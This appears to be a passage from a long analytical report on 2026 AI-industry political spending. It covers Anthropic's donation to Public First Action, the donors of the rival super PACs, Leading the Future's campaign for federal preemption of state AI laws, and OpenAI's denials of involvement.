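A dollar from one donor can replace a dollar from another, so restricting how one gift is used does not limit what the group spends on elections overall. Suppose a nonprofit has $24 million from donors who set no conditions. It plans to spend $13 million on public education and $11 million on elections, because its lawyers read the main-activity rule as limiting election spending to just under half of the total. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit uses that money for the education it had already planned, adds some more, and moves most of its other donors' money to elections.

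| Hypothetical nonprofit | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted money | $24 million | $24 million |
| Restricted gift | $0 | $20 million |
| Spending on education | $13 million | $23 million |
| Spending on elections | $11 million | $21 million |
| Elections as a share of all spending | 46% | 48% |

Election spending nearly doubles, even though none of the company's money goes to an election. The tax rule adds to this effect by tying the limit on election spending to the nonprofit's total spending, which includes education. Without the gift, the nonprofit would have to keep its election spending below $12 million, however eager its donors were. The gift raises that limit to $22 million.

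The nonprofit could also have added the whole $20 million to its education work and left its election budget unchanged, in which case the restriction would have worked as most people would expect. Public First Action has not said enough about its budget for outsiders to know which is closer to what it did.

The public figures fit Anthropic's account. By 30 September the nonprofit had passed about $24.3 million to its super PACs, and it had raised more than $60 million from other donors by the end of June. On these figures, it did not need Anthropic's gift to fund those transfers or to raise its ceiling under the tax rule, since half of $60 million is $30 million. It is harder to say whether the gift freed other money for elections. The group would presumably have wanted to pay for some public education anyway, and it could have used Anthropic's gift for that.

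Some advertisements are also hard to classify. Transformer pointed out that Public First Action's February advertisement promoting Josh Gottheimer does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it did not tell anyone how to vote. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit as a registered sponsor of electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. Anthropic's July wording, which bars any use that would "influence the election" of a candidate, looks strict enough to exclude an advertisement meant to help Gottheimer win. But an advertisement can be meant both to win votes and to change policy, and Anthropic has not said publicly who decides how to classify one.

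### The super PACs' donors

Most of the super PACs' money came from the nonprofit. The table uses FEC data up to 30 September, compiled in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* (all 2026). The last column includes Amodei.

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From people at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $0.1 million |
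| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.1 million |
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1 million | $3.2 million |

The totals overlap because Public First passed about $4.35 million to the other two super PACs. Excluding those transfers, the three raised roughly $29.7 million, a little over four-fifths of it from Public First Action.

Citation Needed lists transfers from the nonprofit totaling $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February, soon after Anthropic's announcement. The timing is consistent with two explanations. The gift may have freed other money almost at once, or the transfers may have been timed for the early March primaries in several states, since a group that wanted to advertise in them would have had to pay by late February anyway.

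If Anthropic's account is true, somebody else paid for those transfers, and the public does not know who. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this argument in April about the first $5.5 million, a sum that has since more than quadrupled. It called the arrangement ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do work this way, but that is a poor defense for a group whose main demand is that AI companies disclose more.

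Citation Needed also describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. On the available figures, this is wrong, because the company itself had supplied about a quarter of the nonprofit's money by June. The description is closer to the truth for one committee, the Public First super PAC, which got about two-thirds of its money from Anthropic employees.

Amodei gave that committee $1 million on 4 May. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for April to June, also lists five Anthropic employees who gave in June:

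- Peter Lofgren gave $999,900.
- Shauna Kravec gave $500,000.
- Jan Leike, who leads the company's work on alignment, gave $400,000.
- Nicholas Joseph gave $250,000.
- Adam Jermyn gave $5,000.

Together with Amodei's gift, this was more than 90% of what the committee raised that quarter. The committee bought no election advertisements itself, but in the same three months it passed $3.3 million to other political committees, and this money did reach elections. It included $2 million given to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June, shortly before the New York primary in which Alex Bores was running.

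Mission Local reported that by June, 45 Anthropic employees had also given $254,000 directly to Bores, and 34 had given about $200,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. Leike's and Lofgren's smaller gifts to the other super PACs in the Public First network bring the total to about $4.6 million.

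These were personal gifts, as Greg Brockman's were on the other side. If Brockman's use of his own money means that OpenAI did not pay for Leading the Future, then Amodei's million did not come from Anthropic either. Brockman and his wife gave the Leading the Future network 25 times as much as Amodei gave Public First. Mission Local found that Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as its chief executive, while OpenAI's employees mostly gave to the side opposing Brockman's.

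Anthropic also has an ordinary corporate PAC. It registered AnthroPAC with the FEC on 3 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each, and it can give directly to candidates. Federal law lets contractors sponsor such committees because the money comes from the staff. AnthroPAC is small beside a super PAC, but its purpose is plainly electoral. Anthropic set it up in the same month that it told Transformer its $20 million donation could not be used to influence federal elections.

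AnthroPAC planned to support both parties, and Anthropic's staff may be less politically uniform than Mission Local's data suggest. In October, Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that co-founder Tom Brown had recently begun giving to Republican causes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, four months before the gift, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

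Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interest. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes how Anthropic supposedly does this. It frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which eliminates its competitors, including startups and open-source models.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei wrote in response that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups buy from Anthropic, so damaging them would make no sense. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, he had told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

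Anthropic repeated the argument in its February announcement, saying that the policies it supported would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. When Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, Amodei wrote that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage.

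This is a good answer on startups, because a company that wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. SB 53, the 2025 state AI bill that Anthropic did most to support, is a poor example of a law that hurts startups, though Sacks may have a case against some of the others proposed that year.

The promise of more scrutiny is less convincing. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose that complying with a safety law cost every covered developer $20 million a year. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, would spend 0.03 percent. The exemption protects a new company only until it starts to become a serious competitor.

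Kahn accepts a version of this point. He writes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This is a sensible defense of regulation, but it does not show that the large chains gain nothing from it.

Anthropic has also asked for more since February. In its July announcement, it said that transparency alone was no longer enough and called for independent evaluation of frontier models, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Sacks objected that such a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. A developer with a large legal and testing staff would probably get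 through such a queue more easily. His objection is therefore stronger against the July proposals than against SB 53, even if small companies remain exempt.

Amodei's answers also leave out foreign competitors. In July Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. There may be sound security reasons for both, but they would also hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, and stopping distillation would protect Anthropic's models from imitation. This makes it hard to accept the company's statement in February that its policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer". Amodei can fairly reply that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

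If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it had made little progress by the summer of 2026. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* described the restriction with some satisfaction, since Anthropic had spent months lobbying for export controls on chips and now faced export controls itself. The restriction does not refute Sacks's accusation that Anthropic had a strategy of regulatory capture, because the strategy could have failed.

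The donor lists contain better evidence against his account. Three employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave a combined $355,000 to the Public First super PACs, including $250,000 from one of them. Their companies would have to obey the same rules, and the donors have no obvious reason to fund an advantage for Anthropic. Three people is a small number, but their donations suggest that at least some people in the industry support these policies because they think AI is dangerous.

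## Leading the Future's case for one national rulebook

Leading the Future's founders, like Anthropic, said the policies they were paying to promote would benefit the whole country. They argued that AI would make Americans richer and more secure if companies could build it quickly, and that state legislatures were getting in the way.

### The launch in August 2025

Leading the Future announced itself on 25 August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push*, 2025), eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*, 2025).

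Leading the Future's launch announcement, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), claimed more than $100 million in commitments. The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the people who support those policies.

In its announcement, Leading the Future promised an agenda "at the federal and state levels" and said it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The announcement did not ask for a single national rulebook, though the group's leaders complained of a "patchwork of regulation" in a separate statement to the Wall Street Journal.

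By November a national law had become the main demand. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, began a $10 million campaign for a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. Newsio (2025) reports that the campaign included television advertisements and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. Trump had called for "one Federal Standard" a few days earlier. On the same day Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, posted a picture of himself at the White House, where he said he was discussing a national framework. The White House was already looking for ways to suppress state AI laws, so the campaign probably helped an existing effort.

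Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and was once a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto came from Democratic politics. Their lead committee mainly passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It had made no independent expenditures of its own by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers.

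### The backers and their interests

The announcement described the founders as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", but the donor lists in Leading the Future's filing for 2025, NOTUS and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* give a different impression.

| Backer | Interest in AI | Gifts on record |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their venture capital firm invests in many AI companies, including OpenAI | $25 million on 22 August 2025 and $25 million on 11 February 2026 |
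| Greg and Anna Brockman | Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder | $25 million on 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Invests in technology companies through his firm, SV Angel | $500,000 to Think Big on 21 October 2025 |
| Joe Lonsdale | Co-founded Palantir and runs the venture capital firm 8VC | $250,000 to American Mission in late 2025, through Lonsdale Enterprises |
| Perplexity | Sells an AI search engine | $100,000 on 22 August 2025 |

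Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about two-thirds of this money and the Brockmans nearly all the rest. Perplexity, the only AI company on the list, gave about 0.1%. The filing shows a $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management, one of Andreessen and Horowitz's companies. The committee attributed the payment to the two men in equal halves, though NOTUS reports that they gave their 2025 money personally.

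The backers had different reasons to want light regulation. A venture capital firm profits when a few of its many small companies become very large, so Andreessen Horowitz has a direct interest in preventing anything that makes life harder for startups. Conway owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. He stood to profit whichever company did better, so he is unlikely to take sides between them.

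### The model copied from crypto

The network took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, points out that Leading the Future planned the same mix of super PACs and nonprofits, along with candidate scorecards like those of a related crypto group.

The group builds a reserve much larger than any single race requires and publicizes its size. It spends part of the money on friendly candidates in both parties, and enough against a few chosen opponents that other politicians notice. Those politicians may then change their positions without the group spending anything on them. If a $10 million campaign against one candidate worries all 535 members of Congress, it costs less than $19,000 per member.

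Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024. Besides campaigning against Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown, they helped two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats, according to NBC News' *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions*. Many of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Transformer quotes an employee of Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors, as saying the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive". A person familiar with Fairshake's approach said, "if you are anti we will tear you apart."

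Fairshake won almost all the races it entered, and the next Congress soon began passing bills the crypto industry wanted. The win rate is weak evidence that the method works, because a committee can pick candidates likely to win anyway. The bills are better evidence, though a Congress elected in a good year for Republicans might have been friendly to crypto without help.

Leading the Future followed the pattern closely. Of the $37.6 million in election spending that Citation Needed counts, half supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the group as a successor to the crypto campaign.

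Leading the Future's imitation of Fairshake had a weakness, which Brad Carson of Public First Action pointed out to NOTUS in early 2026. AI, he said, is a technology "that everyone has a view on", so the industry could not rely on a complacent public. Carson runs the opposing group, but he was probably right. Few voters in 2024 cared how the government regulated cryptocurrency, so politicians could give in to Fairshake with little risk of losing votes. By the time Leading the Future began spending, about seven in ten Americans wanted the government to do more about AI.

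The group's support for both parties also frustrated some White House officials, according to NBC News.

### The case against fifty sets of rules

Leading the Future usually makes its case in a sentence or two, but its allies have set out fuller versions. The first argument is that differing state laws are harder on small companies. A startup that sells a hiring tool online may have customers in a dozen states within a week. If each state defines a hiring tool differently and requires a different notice or test, the startup has to pay lawyers to work out which rules apply, and may have to build several versions of its product. A large company faces the same rules but can spread the cost over millions of customers.

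Bradley (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than a thousand AI bills in state legislatures over a year. Most bills never become law, so this count overstates the burden. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* offers better evidence. It cites Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who warned that his own state's law would "create a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to override such laws. Polis is a more convincing witness than an investor who would have to comply with the law, because he was criticizing his own state. Colorado's legislators later voted to delay the law.

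The argument is therefore strong against laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI, but much weaker against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies.

The second part of the case is that fifty state regimes would slow AI development and give China an advantage, as Stan (2026) summarizes the industry's view in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, wrote at the launch that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it the country's economic strength and national security. If the US and China are only months apart, even short delays could matter.

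Nobody making this argument appears to have measured how much delay state laws cause. The argument also fits awkwardly with the claim that those laws hurt small startups. The American companies furthest ahead in the race with China are among the largest and can most easily afford to comply. A law that ruins small startups might therefore be bad but still have little effect on the most capable models.

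The third part of the case is that Congress should decide the rules. AI products cross state borders, and it is often cheaper for a company to build one product that satisfies the strictest large state than to build several. California's legislature can then in effect write rules for people in Ohio, who have no vote in California, whereas Congress represents both states. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress make this case for a bill they drafted together. They credit California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but say that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

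A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are increasingly setting a de facto national standard. If so, companies are less likely to face fifty conflicting sets of rules, but the complaint about who decides becomes stronger, because a few states are setting rules for the whole country. Supporters of state laws can reply that a standard set by a few states is better than none while Congress fails to act.

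Leading the Future directed little of this argument at Anthropic. Its comments on the other side, such as the Bankman-Fried comparison, were mostly about money and motives. The two sides were not far apart on the principle of a national rulebook, since Anthropic would accept one with strong enough safeguards.

### What would replace the state laws

The main objection to Leading the Future is that it could get preemption without a rulebook, as in the 2025 moratorium. AI companies would then be subject only to general laws, such as those on fraud. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework for AI" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the group had backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard.

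Vlasto answers that the group wants real federal rules. In Axios' *Scoop*, an article on three of its endorsements, he said its candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and "protects the safety of kids, users and communities". Supporters of almost any bill could claim that it serves these goals. The statement doesn't specify whether the developer of a powerful model would have to test it, publish anything or pay a fine.

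Some of the group's allies gave a more specific reply in January 2026. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to block certain state laws for a limited period while lawmakers wrote a lasting framework. Companies would get immediate relief, and states would regain their powers when the block expired if Congress had not acted.

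Companies that dislike state AI laws have a reason to bargain over a federal law that could replace them. If Congress suspends the state laws first, the companies already have what they wanted and can wait, and they might then ask for an extension. A short suspension with a firm end date would reduce this problem, but Congress could always extend it. People who expect Congress to act soon can reasonably accept that risk, but after years without a general AI law, those who doubt it have good reason to ask for the federal standard first.

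### How much money the group had

In January 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported much smaller sums from the filings of the group's super PACs.

| | The group's claim | FEC filings | Difference |
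|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.8 million | About $74 million |
| Cash at the start of 2026 | $70 million | $49.6 million | About $20 million |

The lower figures can be reconstructed from the three committees' contributions and year-end balances. The lead committee received $50.1 million in contributions, Think Big received $500,000 from Conway, and American Mission received $250,000 from Lonsdale. At the end of the year, the lead committee held $39.3 million and the other two each held just over $5 million.

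The missing $20 million in cash could have been in Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not report its balance to the FEC. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million, but the filing shows only $500,000. That is far too little to pay for a $10 million campaign, so the nonprofit clearly had other donors.

The nonprofit can't plausibly explain the whole $74 million gap. If the network had received $125 million and still had $70 million, it would have spent $55 million in about four and a half months. But its super PACs had spent little more than $1 million, and the November campaign cost $10 million. Most of the gap was therefore probably pledges, which fits the group's February statement that donors had committed tens of millions more.

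Later events support this. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million arrived on 11 February. By April the group claimed a total of $140 million, only $15 million more than in January, although Axios reported that $25 million had come in, so at least $10 million of the new money had apparently been counted in January. Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million gift. If the group had counted that too, some of the money it said it had "raised" never arrived.

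Political groups often count pledges in their totals. Doing so especially helps a group built on Fairshake's model, because politicians react to the money they think it has.

### Influencers and Delaware companies

In the spring of 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged them to promote American AI and discuss how China's progress might endanger jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in *ICYMI* (2026) that the nonprofit had used vendors to recruit "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram, and that viewers were not told about the payments. It called the practice deceptive.

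Paying people to make an argument is ordinary in politics, but concealing the payment is harder to defend because viewers who knew about it would probably give the argument less weight. The choice of left-leaning influencers also suggests that the group doubted it could persuade their audiences under its own name.

A second dispute concerned where the super PACs' money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment. When a committee pays a new company, which then pays those who make and place the advertisements, the public may see only the new company's name. The allegation does not establish that the arrangement was illegal,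 but it weakens the usual defense of super PACs that anyone can look up what they do.

### A change of position, and no new money

In 2026 Leading the Future became more willing to support politicians who wanted to regulate AI. It endorsed the Democrats Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said AI needs regulation. It spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It also endorsed two state laws on frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois measure requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets civil penalties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

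Supporting state laws is hard to reconcile with campaigning against a patchwork of them, unless the laws are similar enough to work as one standard. The group may have decided that a few matching state laws were tolerable and might become the model for a federal one. It may also have wanted to stop looking opposed to all regulation when voters wanted more of it. The second reason probably mattered more, since the group was also endorsing candidates whose views on AI differed from its own.

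By then Leading the Future's donors had stopped giving, at least in public. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, but the pause had begun much earlier. Citation Needed puts contributions to the lead committee at $75.1 million, which is exactly the sum of the gifts it had received by 11 February. Anthropic announced its $20 million donation the next day, and the lead committee's donors did not respond with any large, publicly visible gift. They may have given to Build American AI instead, where their names would not appear.

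In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico that his boss regretted ever giving money to the operation. Conway had earlier cut ties with Fairshake after it decided to support Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent, Gerut (2024) reported in *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*. He had given Fairshake $500,000, the same amount he later gave Think Big. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending. The most Leading the Future spent in support of any candidate was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina.

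Conway's regret did the network little harm, because his gift was less than one percent of its money. Bot Mutiny reports that the network still had $34 million in October.

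## OpenAI's claim that Leading the Future does not speak for it

The account of a war between Anthropic and OpenAI is accurate only if OpenAI took part. OpenAI has maintained since the day of Anthropic's announcement that it does not fund campaign groups, and in June it added that Leading the Future does not represent its views.

People who call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" might mean that OpenAI funded it, ran it, or just benefited from its work. OpenAI's denials are mostly about funding and control. Many of its critics care more about who benefited, so the two sides have often argued about different claims.

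### OpenAI's case

Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told staff in his 12 February memo that they could support whomever they liked, but that the company would not be making donations like Anthropic's anytime soon. He told Gold that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending and that he thought it important that AI policy "transcends partisan politics". The rule covered political action committees and 501(c)(4) nonprofits, the kind of group Anthropic had just given to.

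Lehane makes a good point about control. After a company gives money to a super PAC, the people who run the committee decide which candidates to attack and what the advertisements say, but the public still holds the donor responsible. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act in the same season that it spent millions against the law's co-author, Alex Bores. A company that had funded this would have had to explain both positions. OpenAI could have restricted how its money was used, as Anthropic did, but the press still described Anthropic as a campaign donor. OpenAI could still lobby under its own name.

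OpenAI also has reason to want to stay out of party politics, because it must deal with whichever party wins. Leading the Future tried to address this by supporting both parties, but it annoyed people in both. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter in September urging party leaders to reject the group's money.

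On 1 June, OpenAI set out its position more fully in a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). "We have not made donations to any super PACs," it wrote, adding that it had no employee-funded PAC, had given nothing to candidates or campaigns, and would be open about any change. It said Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future (LTF) as private individuals and not for OpenAI. The company added that it "does not direct" what the group does and cannot see how it operates. More broadly, it stated, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

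OpenAI is not among the donors that Leading the Future has disclosed, which supports the company's main point. OpenAI's other leaders did not donate to the super PAC either. Altman's largest political gifts in 2025 were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, and $6,600 to the state's Democratic Party, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman. Warner later introduced a bill to regulate AI, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI had wanted to fund a super PAC through its executives, it would probably have asked more than one of them.

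### Whose money it was

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, and each gave the same amount to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc., for a total of $50 million. Leading the Future had also said the couple would give it $50 million, so the figure has two meanings in the coverage. The group received $25 million from them, a third of everything its lead committee has raised.

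The donation from OpenAI's president to MAGA Inc. complicates the argument for both sides. He gave it the same amount he gave Leading the Future, yet nobody calls MAGA Inc. OpenAI's super PAC. People seem to infer the company's involvement more from what a group campaigns about than from who its donors work for. But a large gift to Trump's super PAC might also help OpenAI, which needs the administration's goodwill. The gift certainly did not help Lehane keep AI policy out of party politics, as he had hoped to do.

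Even if Brockman gave entirely for his own reasons, he may not have been able to separate the gift from his job. He co-founded OpenAI and presumably has a large financial interest in it, so a law that cost the company money would cost him money too. Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that wants more oversight of corporate political spending. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), he says boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's personal giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests.

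The most direct evidence that OpenAI itself paid came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later referred to "the corporate funders".

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network, including its nonprofits, "has ever received funding from OpenAI". An OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI".

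Leamer probably meant Brockman. Leamer told Transformer that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so his "funders" would be the super PAC's donors, whose names are public. People in politics often refer to donors by their employers' names, and Leading the Future probably did the same at its launch, when it described its founders as AI companies.

However, this reading has a gap, because Build American AI clearly had other donors, whom it has not named. OpenAI's June post listed the kinds of political group to which it had given nothing, but did not mention nonprofits. Lehane had ruled out gifts to nonprofits in February and the two later denials covered them, so the omission may be only loose drafting. Outsiders cannot check Build American AI's donors as they can a super PAC's. Still, the denials are specific enough that a secret payment would seriously embarrass OpenAI if it came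 out, which is a reason to believe them.

OpenAI almost certainly did not fund the super PACs, and it probably did not fund the nonprofit. The statement about the Brockmans is true only in a narrow sense, because they supplied about half of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, and some of that group's money went to Build American AI.

### Who ran it

OpenAI said in the June post that it "does not direct" Leading the Future. This denial of control is in the present tense, and OpenAI did not discuss in the post how the group began.

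Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its super PACs for each party and Build American AI, according to Transformer. People in AI policy circles also think he picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. The Tech Oversight Project calls the super PAC Lehane's "brainchild" and notes that Vlasto had earlier helped him lead the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake.

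No one has shown that Leading the Future was Lehane's "brainchild." He was one adviser among several, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had also backed Fairshake, put in their first $25 million three weeks before the Brockmans gave anything. The story about Vlasto is a rumor, which two organizations chose not to address.

Even so, Lehane's advice is better evidence of the company's involvement than Brockman's money. In the June post, which did not name Lehane, OpenAI listed "providing advice" to political organizations among the things employees do in their personal capacities. That description fits an engineer who helps a local candidate at weekends. But Lehane is in charge of OpenAI's political work, so it is hard to see what makes his advice personal when he helps design a political network for the AI industry.

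Lehane's role is also hard to reconcile with the spokeswoman's statement that OpenAI had not "been involved with" Build American AI. If he advised on setting up that nonprofit, the statement is true only if his advice did not count as involvement or was not given on OpenAI's behalf. She acknowledged that he was among those consulted in 2025 but said he had no current role.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI directed the group once it was running. Leamer wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say", but also that they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. Hunt said those two made every decision about candidates, policy and operations. In interviews that spring, Lehane said he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". Brockman said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

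In the June post, OpenAI also condemned astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Within days, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had been running anonymous accounts on X. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI disliked the group's methods and could not stop them. One could also argue, more speculatively, that OpenAI knew the story was coming and wanted to distance itself beforehand.

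OpenAI's chief political strategist helped shape Leading the Future at the start, a role the company has played down. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has directed the group since.

### Whose interests it served

In 2025, OpenAI and Leading the Future both wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Sacha Haworth, who leads the Tech Oversight Project, called the two organizations "two sides of the same coin" and argued that the super PAC was spending tens of millions of dollars to block candidates who would pass the strongest safety laws, "which OpenAI also opposes".

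In the spring of 2026, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and Build American AI did so soon afterwards. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both that bill and the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future had come to support. Leading the Future had therefore moved toward OpenAI's position and away from that of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had given it twice as much as the Brockmans had.

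Build American AI's endorsement of the Illinois bill could be a sign of OpenAI's influence, though critics would have little reason to object to influence that made the group friendlier to regulation. Leading the Future was also still waiting for Brockman's second $25 million that spring, which gave it a reason to stay close to OpenAI whether or not anybody asked it to. But there are other explanations for the endorsement, since the bill had already passed and voters wanted more regulation. Build American AI also criticized the bill's requirement for outside audits of frontier models, while by September OpenAI was backing two bills in Congress that would require independent audits.

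The two still had a common interest in getting data centers built. Yildirim describes an Axios report that OpenAI is among the backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on data center standards and head off construction moratoriums. It will reportedly start in 2027. If the alliance is a 501(c)(4) and OpenAI funds it, the company will have dropped part of the rule Lehane described in February.

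Shared interests are weak evidence of ownership. Lighter rules would have saved money for every company that builds frontier models, including Meta, Google and Anthropic, and nobody thinks Leading the Future belonged to all of them. Shared interests are also weak evidence that OpenAI benefited in practice, since by the summer of 2026 the super PAC was losing the company goodwill among Democrats, reporters and its own staff.

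### Protests and donations by OpenAI's employees

One OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had been raising concerns about Leading the Future with Lehane's department for weeks before the June post. They also objected to some of OpenAI's own policy positions. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

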